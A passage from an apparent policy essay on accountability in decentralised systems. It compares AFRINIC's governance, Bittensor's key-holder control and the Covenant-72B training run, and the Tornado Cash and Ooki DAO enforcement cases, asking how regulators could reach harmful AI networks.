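| Graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated or serious breaches | No. After warnings, the main penalty was losing the addresses. |
| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | No |
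| The state respects the group's right to organise itself | Weakly. Courts applied ordinary company law and chose who ran AFRINIC. |
| Larger systems have several layers of organisation | Yes, but ICANN and the other registries could not break the deadlock. |

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, used 91 studies to test whether communities with each principle on the list tended to succeed and those without it tended to fail. The evidence supported the principles well, although the researchers split three of them in two, for instance separating watching the users from watching the condition of the resource. They also warned against treating the list as a blueprint.

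AFRINIC's most damaging gaps were in sanctions and dispute settlement. A member that receives a small penalty learns that others are watching and still has a reason to stay and comply, but a member facing a penalty worth more than $100 million has a strong reason to spend heavily on lawyers. Cloud Innovation might have sued over a small penalty too, to avoid a precedent, but the registry could have tested its rule with much less at stake.

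Earlier monitoring would have helped even more. AFRINIC issued the four blocks over three years, so if it had found a problem with the first, it could have declined to issue the rest. Refusing new addresses is much easier than recovering ones already issued. In 2013, another of Lu's companies asked ARIN for more than a million addresses. According to Curran, ARIN refused because Lu would not supply information it had repeatedly requested. ARIN is also a member-run nonprofit, so AFRINIC's troubles do not prove that the model always fails.

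### How far the evidence on commons extends

Ostrom chose to study small resources, each within one country and used by 50 to 15,000 people who depended heavily on it. AFRINIC's membership falls within that range, but its members are organisations in dozens of countries, and most of them never meet. Unlike villagers who overgraze a pasture and go hungry with their neighbours, a company that leases African addresses to customers in Hong Kong can prosper even if African networks run short.

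The 91 studies also concern natural resources, and they are better evidence of which features accompany success than of which features cause it. For example, stable communities may find it easier both to adopt graduated fines and to preserve their forests.

Membership is a bigger obstacle for AI. In a fishery, the people who set the rules suffer when someone breaks them. If AI companies formed a similar association, much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside it, so the members might overlook one another's breaches. Ostrom's principles therefore give more support to a body that protects something its members share, such as a registry of identifiers, than to one that protects the public from its members.

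### AFRINIC and the five questions

1. Who can change the rules? The members and their elected board. Since 2023, a court has also been able to act through its receiver.
2. Whom can a state order? AFRINIC, its directors and its receiver, all through the courts of Mauritius.
3. Whom can a regulator, court or victim penalise? AFRINIC, as Cloud Innovation showed by having its accounts frozen. AFRINIC can also penalise its members under their contract.
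4. Does the penalty stop the conduct? Withdrawal probably would, if other networks respected it, but court orders have kept AFRINIC from carrying it out against Cloud Innovation.
5. Can users leave or fork? Hardly. Anyone can copy the public database, but a rival registry is useless unless networks worldwide accept its records. Members that dislike how AFRINIC is run have to win its elections or go to court.

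## Bittensor: a decentralised AI network with a small group of key holders

A court in Mauritius could put a receiver in charge of AFRINIC because AFRINIC is a company. Bittensor's developers want an AI network that nobody can take over in that way, but for now a few people can rewrite its software. Bittensor is a blockchain that pays people to do AI work, and they can take part anonymously. Jacob Steeves, a former machine-learning engineer at Google, and Ala Shaabana, a computer scientist, founded it in 2019. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, called it the largest decentralised AI project by market value, at about $2.1 billion.

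### How the network pays for AI work

Bittensor consists of more than a hundred subnets, each a separate market for one kind of AI work, such as answering prompts, storing data or training a model. Whoever creates a subnet defines the work and the rules for scoring it. Participants called miners do the work, and validators set them tasks and score the results. The network pays both groups in its token, TAO.

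The network creates new TAO each time it adds a block of transactions to its ledger. Weiss (2025) reported that the amount created halved in December 2025, as the software had always scheduled. The network now creates half a TAO per block, according to Bittensor's documentation, or about 3,600 a day. At the April 2026 price of roughly $290, that was worth about $1 million a day. Since February 2025, each subnet has also had its own token, called alpha. A subnet's share of the new TAO depends largely on demand for its alpha, so investors raise the subnet's income when they buy alpha and reduce it when they sell.

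Within a subnet, a formula called Yuma Consensus combines the validators' scores about every 72 minutes. It takes the median score for each miner, weighted by each validator's stake (the tokens it has committed, including any entrusted to it by others). Suppose three validators with 45%, 30% and 25% of the stake give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. The median is 0.8, because adding up the stake from the lowest score to the highest passes 50% there, so the two smaller validators outvote the largest. If the largest had 55%, the median would be 0.2 regardless of the other scores. The formula also cuts back outlying scores and pays validators less for straying from the consensus. Anyone with more than half of a subnet's stake therefore decides which miners get paid.

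### Training Covenant-72B over the internet

The network's best-known product is Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Covenant AI, a company that ran three subnets, organised the training. Most large models are trained in one data centre because thousands of processors must constantly exchange results. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants in different places trained this model in repeated rounds over ordinary internet connections.

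1. Each participant trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps on data assigned to it.
2. It worked out how its copy had changed and kept only the largest changes, 64 out of every 4,096 values. It stored the rest for later rounds. It also rounded each value it kept so that it took up only two bits. Together, these two steps made each upload more than 146 times smaller.
3. It put the changes in online storage run by Cloudflare, where a validator tested a sample to see whether they improved the model's predictions. If they helped more on random data than on the assigned data, the participant had probably copied someone else's work and got a negative score.
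4. The validator chose the best contributions. All the participants downloaded these, averaged them and so began the next round with identical models.

Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, but scored lower than that model on several other tests. LLaMA-2 came out in 2023, so Covenant-72B was far behind the best models of its own year. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, still called it "a meaningful win" for distributed training.

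Anyone could join without approval, but participants needed expensive equipment. TAO Daily, an outlet that covers the Bittensor community, reports in *The Bittensor Schism* that more than 70 contributors had commodity processors and home internet connections. But Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre processors.

### Two signatures out of three

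Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, distinguishes between how many computers a system runs on and how many people decide what it does. iProUP's *El mito de la descentralización total* (2026) calls these architectural and political decentralisation. Bittensor has widely spread miners but concentrated political control.

According to Blockworks' *Token Transparency*, a 2026 disclosure filing on the network, the Rao Foundation runs the nodes that validate blocks. Steeves works there as a core developer. Other people can run a node and check the ledger, but Bittensor's *Chain consensus* explains that only approved nodes can add blocks or finalise them.

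A group called the Triumvirate controls the software through three keys, any two of which are enough to upgrade or pause the whole chain. The key holders work for the Opentensor Foundation, which Steeves ran until February 2026. The foundation has not published their names. Owners of TAO have no vote on upgrades and can only influence which subnets receive new tokens, by choosing where to stake.

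An older page of Bittensor's documentation said that an attacker would have to compromise a Triumvirate member and also control a majority of a Senate, whose seats went to the largest validators. By mid-2026, Bittensor's *Governance* stated that there was no on-chain voting and that developers had removed the Senate's code, so anyone relying on the older page would have believed in a protection that no longer existed.

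If a captor has a 20% chance of winning over each trustee, as in the first section's illustration, a two-of-three rule reduces the risk of capture from 20% to about 10%, assuming the three are independent. But the Triumvirate's members all work for the same foundation, so somebody with influence over it might sway all three at once. Bittensor would probably also fail the CLARITY Act's test of whether persons "under common control" control a blockchain.

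### How few wallets control a subnet

Anyone with a majority of a subnet's stake can control its scores, and so take over the subnet without the Triumvirate's keys. Lui and Sun measured how hard that would be. Both work at FLock.io, a competing decentralised AI company, but their data come from Bittensor's public ledger. They collected 6.7 million daily records of 121,567 wallets from March 2023 to 12 February 2025, covering all 64 subnets that then existed. Each record gave a wallet's stake, reward and performance score.

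They used three main measures of concentration.

- The Gini coefficient is the average difference between two holdings, divided by twice the average holding. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one holder out of many has everything.
- The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of everyone's shares. It is 1 for a single owner and 1/*n* for *n* equal owners.
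- The smallest controlling coalition is the fewest wallets that together hold 51% of the stake. Researchers also call this number the Nakamoto coefficient, after Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor.

In a hypothetical subnet, five wallets hold 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% of the stake. The two largest together hold 65%, so the smallest coalition that can reach 51% is two wallets. The HHI is 0.16 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 + 0.0144 + 0.0064, or about 0.27. If 95 miners then join without staking anything, neither figure changes.

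| Measure | Five wallets | The same five plus 95 with no stake |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| HHI | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Smallest coalition | 2 wallets (40% of them) | 2 wallets (2% of them) |

The Gini coefficient has more than tripled, even though the newcomers have not changed who controls the subnet. This affects how to interpret the study, because most of the wallets in it belonged to miners, who do not need a large stake to do their work.

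Lui and Sun found an average Gini coefficient of 0.98 for stake, and in the median subnet the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of it. These figures overstate the concentration, for the reason shown in the table. The average HHI of 0.14 is more informative. Seven equal owners would produce the same HHI, so ownership is concentrated but well short of a monopoly. Among validators alone, the top 1% still held about 65% of the stake on average.

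In more than half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together control 51% of the stake. In a subnet with 500 wallets, that means four at most. Larger and older subnets tended to be less concentrated. Rewards also followed stake more closely than performance. For validators, the correlation between stake and reward was between 0.80 and 0.95 in most subnets, while for miners the correlation between performance and reward was only 0.10 to 0.30.

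The number of wallets can overstate or understate how many people control the stake. One person may own several wallets, but a validator's wallet may also hold stake from hundreds of people who could move it elsewhere if the validator misbehaved. Lui and Sun proposed capping each wallet's counted stake at the 88th percentile, so that a majority would require more wallets. A rich holder could avoid the cap by splitting the stake among new wallets, unless the network could tell who owned them.

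The study's data stop the day before Bittensor introduced subnet tokens, so the exact figures describe an older system. They also don't cover control of the network's software, which takes only two of the three key holders.

### Covenant AI leaves

On 9 April 2026, a few weeks after Covenant-72B brought Bittensor wide attention, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported a statement by Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, who called Bittensor's promise that no single entity controlled it "a lie". He alleged that Steeves still controlled the Triumvirate in practice and made changes whenever he chose. He also accused Steeves of suspending payments of new tokens to Covenant's subnets, removing its power to moderate its own community channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete, and selling tokens publicly to put pressure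 on the company.

Steeves denied the accusations the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He wrote that he could not suspend payments. He said he had sold some of his alpha in Covenant's three subnets because they were not running, and that this had reduced their income as anyone's sale would. He put the sales at under 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts in one channel, but said that Dare was removing honest criticism and that he had soon restored Dare's ability to delete posts. Steeves did not answer the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate.

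TAO fell 15% within two hours of Dare's announcement, from $338 to $285, and later dropped to about $262. TAO Daily reported that Dare sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or $10 million, from his wallets within hours of the announcement, and that losses across all subnet tokens exceeded $300 million. Many in the community called the exit a rug pull, in which a project's insiders sell their holdings and leave other investors with the losses. The owner of another subnet said that Steeves had built the first versions of two of Covenant's subnets and had given Dare control of one for free.

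Steeves's explanation of the lost income is plausible, because subnet payments respond to sales, and neither The Block nor TAO Daily reported a Triumvirate transaction behind the change. But this only partly answers Dare, because a co-founder with large holdings can cut a subnet's income by selling, without breaking a rule or asking permission, and the subnet has nowhere to appeal. Dare's own sale gave his customers and investors good reason to be angry, but his complaint about the Triumvirate's structure was also accurate. Bittensor's documentation confirms that three foundation keys control the software, though nobody has proven that Steeves directs the people who hold them.

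Steeves responded by proposing that investors should be able to replace a subnet's owner. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) sets out the rules that took effect in July. Holders can lock up their alpha to build "conviction", which grows over time. Once a subnet is a year old and total conviction exceeds 10% of its tokens, ownership goes to the account with the most conviction. In August, another upgrade required one account to reach 18% by itself, according to Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order*.

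Conviction approaches the locked amount gradually, reaching about 63% of it after 43 days. An investor who locked a quarter of the eligible tokens would pass 18% after about 55 days and could take over the subnet if nobody else, including the owner, had more conviction. This rule protects investors from an owner who sells out and leaves, but it also gives a rich company or a government an open way to buy control. Both the upgrade that introduced the rule and the one that changed the threshold a month later took effect without a vote by token holders.

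### Promises to give up the keys

When Steeves announced in February 2026 that he had stepped down as chief executive of the Opentensor Foundation, he acknowledged that the foundation still ran key nodes and paid for development. TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search* reports that he saw this as a weakness, especially once governments took notice, and wanted a chain that was harder to shut down. He aimed to spread the nodes among several organisations within six months and to introduce on-chain governance by the end of the year.

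Progress has been slower. A draft of Bittensor's documentation from 19 June said the new governance system would be "live as of June 24th". But Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated on 3 August, said the system was still in development. The project's list of upgrades up to November includes new trading tools and wallet features, but not a transfer of the Triumvirate's powers or a switch to independent validators. Steeves published a new roadmap in June that aims for full decentralisation by around December 2027.

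Steeves defends the delay by comparing Bittensor with Bitcoin, whose inventor guided it for about two and a half years before leaving, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation* ("Const" is his online name). The argument has some merit, because a small group can repair a serious bug in hours. But the same group decides when the system is ready, and it has missed its own target dates.

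The planned system would keep the Triumvirate. Up to 20 approved proposers could submit changes, and two of the three Triumvirate members would have to agree within seven days. A second group of up to 32 of the largest validators and most successful subnet owners would then have one or two days to object. The change would go ahead unless at least 51% of them voted no. With all 32 seats filled, 17 people would have to organise within those one or two days to block an upgrade. Until those seats are filled, the second stage provides no check.

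An early draft of the code, *Governance V1* (l0r1s, 2025), described the proposers' accounts as "mostly controlled by OTF", the Opentensor Foundation. If that arrangement survives, the foundation could still decide which changes go to a vote. The plan would limit the key holders' power without making Bittensor ownerless.

### What a regulator could do now and after the handover

Suppose a subnet starts paying miners to break into hospital computers. Today a regulator could order the Opentensor Foundation to identify the key holders, then order two of them to approve an upgrade that ends the subnet's rewards. If they refused, the regulator could order the Rao Foundation to stop the nodes. This would work only if the regulator's courts had jurisdiction over the foundations and key holders, but the regulator would at least know which organisations to approach. A government that wanted to cut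 off a subnet for political reasons could use the same procedure.

Cutting off the rewards would end the miners' income from Bittensor, but it would not switch off their machines. The miners could find another buyer. They could also fork the network, since its code is open source, but a fork would need a token people were willing to buy.

Under the planned system, the regulator would need a proposer to submit the change, two Triumvirate members to approve it, and fewer than 17 of the 32 reviewers to object. Changes pass by default, so indifferent reviewers would help the regulator. A sanction would be slower than it is now but still possible.

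If the key holders later gave up even these powers, nobody could carry out such an order alone. The regulator would have to turn to node operators and intermediaries. Blocks currently become final only when validating nodes with more than two thirds of the voting weight agree. If that rule stays, a state that could order the operators of nodes with one third of the weight to stop could freeze the whole network, but it could not stop only the harmful subnet. Exchanges could refuse to trade TAO, and cloud companies could stop renting processors to the subnet's miners. Victims might try to sue the token holders, an approach American courts have begun to test.

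### Stopping a model that many people train

Training can also lack accountability. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that a fully decentralised run might leave "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". They use "decentralised" only for training without a central coordinator, not for one company using several data centres. Without a coordinator, the network can replace a participant who drops out and carry on.

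Covenant-72B had part of this resilience. Its organisers kept slightly more participants active than each round needed, so a replacement was always ready. The run would have continued if an ordinary participant had left or been ordered by a court to stop. But parts of the run were centralised. The validator chose whose work counted, everyone exchanged results through Cloudflare, and the developers adjusted the training schedule when fewer participants joined than expected. An order to Covenant AI or Cloudflare would probably have stopped or seriously delayed the run. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised, although some developers were aiming for it.

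The small amount of computing power involved also limits the immediate danger. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly a twentieth of the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to stay ahead, because these companies can adopt any improvement in decentralised training themselves. They therefore think export controls on chips will remain useful. They also see benefits in cheap models that no company owns, and suggest that governments may not need to intervene if such models stay well behind the frontier.

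But a regulator has to act before the training ends, because Covenant AI released the finished model and several intermediate versions with open weights and can no longer recall them. Training on Bittensor also continued after Covenant AI left. BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026) reports that another subnet team, Chutes, announced an 8-billion-parameter run in September that cost $6,500.

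### Bittensor and the five questions

| Question | Now | Under the planned governance system |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the rules? | Any two of three unnamed foundation employees | Two of three Triumvirate members, once a proposer has submitted a change and unless a majority of reviewers objects |
| Whom can a state order? | The two foundations, the key holders, subnet owners and intermediaries | The same people, plus node operators in several countries if the switch to independent validators goes ahead |
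| Whom can a regulator, court or victim penalise? | The foundations, and any subnet owner or miner whom it can identify | Subnet owners and miners, if it can identify them. The foundations would have less to answer for. |
| Does the penalty stop the conduct? | It can end the rewards or pause the chain, but miners' machines and released models keep running. | Only if a change gets through both stages, or enough node operators and intermediaries comply |
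| Can users leave or fork? | Yes. Covenant AI left with its team and its models. | Yes, but a fork still has to attract miners and buyers for its token. |

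## Tornado Cash and Ooki DAO: penalties where no company is in charge

Bittensor's developers hope to give up control of their network by around December 2027. The developers of Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from, gave up control of its core in 2020, and the founders of Ooki DAO, a trading platform, handed control to token holders in 2021. American and Dutch authorities have since tried to punish people connected with the two projects. Neither is an AI system, but hardly any AI developers have given up control of a network in this way, so writers on decentralised AI use these cases to predict what the law could do about such a network. Tornado Cash is Hu and Rong's main example of the incapacitation gap. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) list unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining crypto and AI, though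 they note that mainstream AI developers have yet to adopt decentralised governance.

### How Tornado Cash hides a payment

On a public blockchain, anyone who learns which account is yours can see every payment into or out of it. Alexey Pertsev, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov launched Tornado Cash in 2019 to prevent this kind of tracing. Judge Don Willett (2024) describes how it works in *Van Loon versus Department of the Treasury*. A user pays a fixed sum, such as 100 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), into a shared pool and receives a kind of password. Whoever has the password can later withdraw 100 ether to a different account. The program checks that the password matches a deposit without revealing which one.

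Each user's privacy depends on how many others use the same pool, because a withdrawal could belong to any of them. It also depends on everyone paying in the same amount, since an unusual sum would identify its owner. The Ethereum pools take 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether, according to Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone's *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025). Withdrawals also incur a network fee, and paying it from the account that made the deposit would link that account to the withdrawal. Third parties called relayers can pay the fee instead and keep a small part of the withdrawal.

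At first the developers could change the pools' code. In 2020 they held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, after which at least twenty of the smart contracts, including the pools, could no longer be changed or removed. The developers then created a DAO whose members vote with a token called TORN. The DAO can start new projects and change optional features, such as the register of relayers, but it has no power over the pools.

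This protected users' deposits when the DAO was captured. In May 2023 an attacker submitted a proposal that resembled an earlier one but contained a hidden function. After token holders approved it, the attacker used the function to create 1.2 million votes, against about 700,000 genuine ones, and took over the DAO. The attacker could take tokens that voters had locked up, but could not take users' deposits from the pools.

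Some people use Tornado Cash for ordinary privacy. One American donated to Ukraine through it because he feared Russian hackers would otherwise find him. But North Korea's Lazarus Group used it to launder stolen funds.

### The sanctions of August 2022

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, added the Tornado Cash website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address to its sanctions list. Americans may not deal with the property of anyone on the list. The Treasury said that Tornado Cash had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019. A Dutch court later put the figure at $1.2 billion, traced to 36 thefts under strict criteria, or $2.2 billion under looser ones. In November 2022 OFAC replaced the listing with one that described Tornado Cash as an organisation run through its DAO.

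Intermediaries reacted within days. GitHub took down the project's code and suspended the developers' accounts. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, froze the USDC held at the blacklisted addresses. Infura and Alchemy, which connect many cryptocurrency wallets to Ethereum, blocked requests to the listed contracts. None of these companies could switch off the pools, and users could still reach them by running the necessary software on their own computers. GitHub restored the code after OFAC explained in September that people could still publish and study it.

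### Why the Fifth Circuit said the pools were not property

Six users sued the Treasury and lost in a Texas district court in August 2023. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed that decision in November 2024 in an opinion by Judge Willett.

The Treasury had relied mainly on a 1977 law that lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, but the law does not define property. Willett consulted dictionaries from the period and concluded that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can usually keep others out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the pools, and even the North Korean hackers the Treasury was targeting could withdraw their money.

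The Treasury cited its own regulations, which define property to include "contracts of any nature" and "services of any nature". Willett answered that a contract needs at least two parties, and a smart contract nobody controls has only one, the user. The district court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to whoever puts in a coin. But a vending machine has an owner who can restock or unplug it, while nobody can shut down the pools. Willett took "services" to mean human effort, and called the pools a tool people use in providing a service.

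The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash had an interest in the pools because it profited from them. Willett found that the pools paid nothing to their creators, and that the fees came from the register of relayers, which the DAO can change, and went to holders who had locked up their TORN.

The judgment is narrow. The court did not decide whether the Treasury could blacklist the DAO as an organisation, and it accepted that people can own smart contracts they are able to change or disconnect. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash*, a law firm's note, points out that many DAOs keep some control of their networks and so probably could not use this defence. Congress could also change the law, for example by forbidding payments to listed addresses whether or not anybody owns them, so that the meaning of "property" would no longer matter.

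Until Congress does so, developers can protect a program from this particular sanction by permanently giving up their power to change it. The CLARITY Act's exemption would reward a similar step, and in both cases developers lose the ability to correct mistakes.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash, but not Semenov, from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, saying that it was exercising its discretion. In April the Texas district court permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing the sanctions against Tornado Cash.

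### The prosecutions of Pertsev and Storm

Dutch police arrested Pertsev two days after the sanctions. In May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch sentenced him to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. According to the court's summary, Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), the judges held that Tornado Cash did the laundering and that its founders were responsible because it worked exactly as they had built it. Pertsev said that its design made it impossible for him to prevent abuse. The judges replied that if he had wanted to act against abuse, he should have built in a way to do it. They also found that he knew about the thefts, discussed them in chat groups and kept improving the tool until his arrest.

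The lack of control over Tornado Cash counted in the software's favor in Texas but against its developer in the Netherlands. The two judgments are consistent because the Fifth Circuit asked who owned the pools, while the Dutch court asked who was to blame for building and developing the tool. *Van Loon* therefore offers little reassurance to a developer who hopes to escape punishment by giving up control.

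Pertsev is appealing. *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, published by the DeFi Education Fund, which supports him, reports the arguments of his lawyer, Judith de Boer. She says that prosecutors do not charge a car manufacturer when somebody uses its car to escape from a crime, and asks whether a developer should be responsible forever for code that he cannot change. The comparison with cars is weak, because the court found that Pertsev knew of specific thefts while he was still adding features. Her question is harder to answer, because the pools may run for decades and the Dutch judgment gives no date after which their creators would stop being liable for new crimes. The court did not need to set one, since Pertsev was still working on the project when police arrested him.

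Pertsev left detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. According to L33tz in *Pertsev Appeal*, his defence has asked the prosecution for information about Chainalysis, the software used to trace the payments. In 2026 the court had still not set a date for the main hearing, which his supporters hoped would be in 2027.

Storm went on trial in the United States in July 2025. After four weeks, the jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions, as Foley's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers* explains. The conviction carries up to five years in prison.

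Roman Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him. At a hearing in April 2026, she asked a prosecutor whether creating Tornado Cash was in itself a crime. The prosecutor said no but suggested that maintaining it could be, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. Prosecutors argue that Storm deployed and updated the system while collecting millions of dollars in fees, knowing that sanctioned hackers were using it. The defence replies that maintaining a lawful tool for ordinary users does not make him an accomplice of criminals who use it, as reported in Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*.

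A Justice Department official said after the verdict that the department would not approve new charges over truly decentralised software that merely automates payments between users, but its New York office asked to try Storm again. In August 2026, Failla had still not ruled on the acquittal. She moved the retrial to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Storm could face up to 40 years in prison if convicted on both remaining charges.

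The two prosecutions give developers conflicting incentives. If developers are guilty because they maintain a program, abandoning it after launch is safer than staying to repair it. But under the Dutch reasoning, a developer who launches a program with no way to stop abuse may already have done wrong.

### How far use fell

Two studies measured how the sanctions affected Tornado Cash. The researchers could count every deposit and withdrawal without anyone's cooperation because the transactions appear on a public ledger. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, covers Ethereum. Cristodaro and colleagues tracked Ethereum and two smaller networks, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, until June 2025.

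| Measure | Brownworth and colleagues | Cristodaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions | Fell by about 72% | Fell by more than 90% within a month on all three networks |
| Users | Far fewer distinct accounts | New users fell by more than 90% within four weeks |
| Money in the pools | Rose above its earlier level in all but the largest type of pool | Fell by more than two thirds on Ethereum within 18 months |
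| After the delisting in March 2025 | Published before the delisting | No visible recovery, although the abstract speaks of a partial one |

The studies agree that use fell steeply and stayed low for years. The 72% figure is the safer one for Ethereum. Cristodaro and colleagues report an average of more than 3,800 deposits a week there before the sanctions, but they count only about 202,000 deposits from 2020 to mid-2025. Even if all of them had come before August 2022, the average would have been about 1,500 a week. The 3,800 average may come from an unusually busy period, and if so, comparing later weeks with it exaggerates the fall.

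The disagreement about money in the pools matters because a well-filled pool still offers privacy to anyone willing to risk using it. It arises partly because the 100-ether pool, which Brownworth and colleagues found had not recovered, holds most of the money. But the loss also appears smaller in the later study's counts than in its text. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits for each type of pool and multiplying by the pool's size gives about 148,000 ether still inside in June 2025, nearly nine tenths of it in the 100-ether pool. That is about a quarter less than the study's figure of 200,000 ether before the sanctions. Tornado Cash therefore probably remained usable, although it lost most of its traffic.

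### Which intermediaries complied

Hu and Rong cite Cristodaro and colleagues as saying that use of Tornado Cash fell because intermediaries complied with the sanctions, but that study attributes the fall more to users' fear of prosecution and damage to their reputations. Brownworth and colleagues also found the strongest reaction among users. The actions of GitHub, Circle and the connection services must have discouraged some users, but neither study separates this effect from fear of the law.

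Brownworth and colleagues measured compliance with the sanctions among the intermediaries that process Ethereum's transactions. Public blockchains are meant to offer censorship resistance, which Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025) defines as unhampered access. A transaction takes effect only when it enters a block. Specialist firms called builders assemble most blocks from waiting transactions, and a randomly chosen participant, the proposer, picks which block to add to the ledger. Builders could obey the sanctions by leaving out transactions that involved Tornado Cash.

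Some block builders complied with the sanctions by excluding Tornado Cash transactions, but too few to keep them off the blockchain. The share of blocks containing these transactions generally rose after the sanctions. When a Texas court ruled for the Treasury in August 2023, several large builders began to comply, and just two builders then accounted for more than half of the blocks that still included such transactions. Money did not seem to be their motive, since those blocks earned lower fees than the others. Brownworth and colleagues think the motive was philosophical.

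Partial compliance by block builders achieves little because it only delays transactions. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so if builders who ignore the sanctions produce one block in ten, a Tornado Cash user waits two minutes on average. If they produce one in a hundred, the wait is 20 minutes, which a thief with $100 million to launder can tolerate. Only a nearly complete refusal would stop the pools. That was possible because there were so few builders, which is why Brownworth and colleagues call Ethereum's resistance to censorship fragile.

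### Whether punishment had any effect

Hu and Rong write that punishment, sanctions and even imprisonment "had no causal purchase on the running code". This is correct if it refers only to the code. No legal penalty has changed the pools' code, and the pools work today as they did in 2020. But Hu and Rong go further and conclude that deterrence failed because the threat of prison did not affect how the protocol operated.

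The fall in use is evidence against that conclusion. A mixer needs many users to work well, so a government that scares most of them away makes it less effective for the rest, including criminals who ignore sanctions. The record also does not show that arresting Pertsev had no effect. Dutch police arrested him in the same week as the sanctions, and much of the evidence is weekly counts, which cannot be used to separate the effects of the two events. He was convicted 21 months later, when use was already very low.

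But sanctions deter law-abiding people most, and the Treasury wanted to stop North Korean hackers. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reported in March 2024 that the Lazarus Group had returned to Tornado Cash after using another mixer, Sinbad. Authorities had been able to seize Sinbad a few months earlier because people ran it and held the money. The hackers' return to a mixer with no operator supports Hu and Rong on the point that matters most to a victim of theft.

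Their argument also applies imperfectly to AI. Ethereum's participants run the pools for anyone who pays the fee, and a pool that nobody uses costs nothing to keep. An AI agent needs processors that somebody has to pay for every day. If sanctions drove away 72% of an agent's customers, it might run out of money and stop, unless it had savings or a backer. Spore.fun's agents pay their own computing bills, so a loss of income could shut them down, which no sanction could do to Tornado Cash.

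### Ooki DAO's attempt to leave regulators with nobody to sue

Ooki DAO began as an ordinary company, bZeroX, founded by Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner. Its software let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. American law allows this only on registered exchanges, which must check their customers' identities. The founders kept administrator keys that let them update the software or suspend trading.

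In August 2021 they transferred control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki. Kistner had told the community that the founders would be unable to do anything when regulators asked them to comply, because they would have "given it all to the community". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) later quoted this against them. In September 2022 the company and its founders settled with the CFTC for $250,000, and the CFTC sued the DAO in San Francisco the same day.

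A lawsuit cannot begin until the defendant has received the papers, but Ooki DAO had no office or officers to receive them. The CFTC submitted the papers through the help chat box on Ooki's website and announced this in Ooki's discussion forum. Four organisations, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, objected that a DAO was a technology and could not be served. Judge William Orrick told the commission to serve at least one identifiable token holder too, so it served Bean and Kistner. In December 2022 he ruled that this was enough. People involved with Ooki had discussed the case online, so they clearly knew about it.

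Orrick also had to decide whether a plaintiff could sue the DAO. California law recognises an "unincorporated association", a group of two or more people joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. Churches and clubs often have this status without registering. The courts ask whether the group acts under a common name and whether fairness requires treating it as a legal entity. Ooki's token holders ran a business together under one name by voting. Orrick noted that the CFTC was suing this group of people, so it did not matter whether anyone could sue software.

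Nobody appeared in court for the DAO, so Orrick entered a default judgment against it in June 2023. The judgment fined Ooki DAO $643,542, permanently banned it from trading and from registering with the CFTC, and ordered it to take down its website. The order also covered web hosts and domain registrars, so the CFTC could close the site without help from token holders.

A default judgment is weak evidence of how a contested case would end, because the judge accepts the plaintiff's factual claims as true. The Ooki judgment did establish that a group cannot avoid a lawsuit by having no address, but the smart contracts remained on the blockchain. Unlike Tornado Cash's developers, Ooki's founders had passed on the administrator keys instead of destroying them, so its token holders could have voted to stop the trading that the court had found illegal.

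### When token holders become partners

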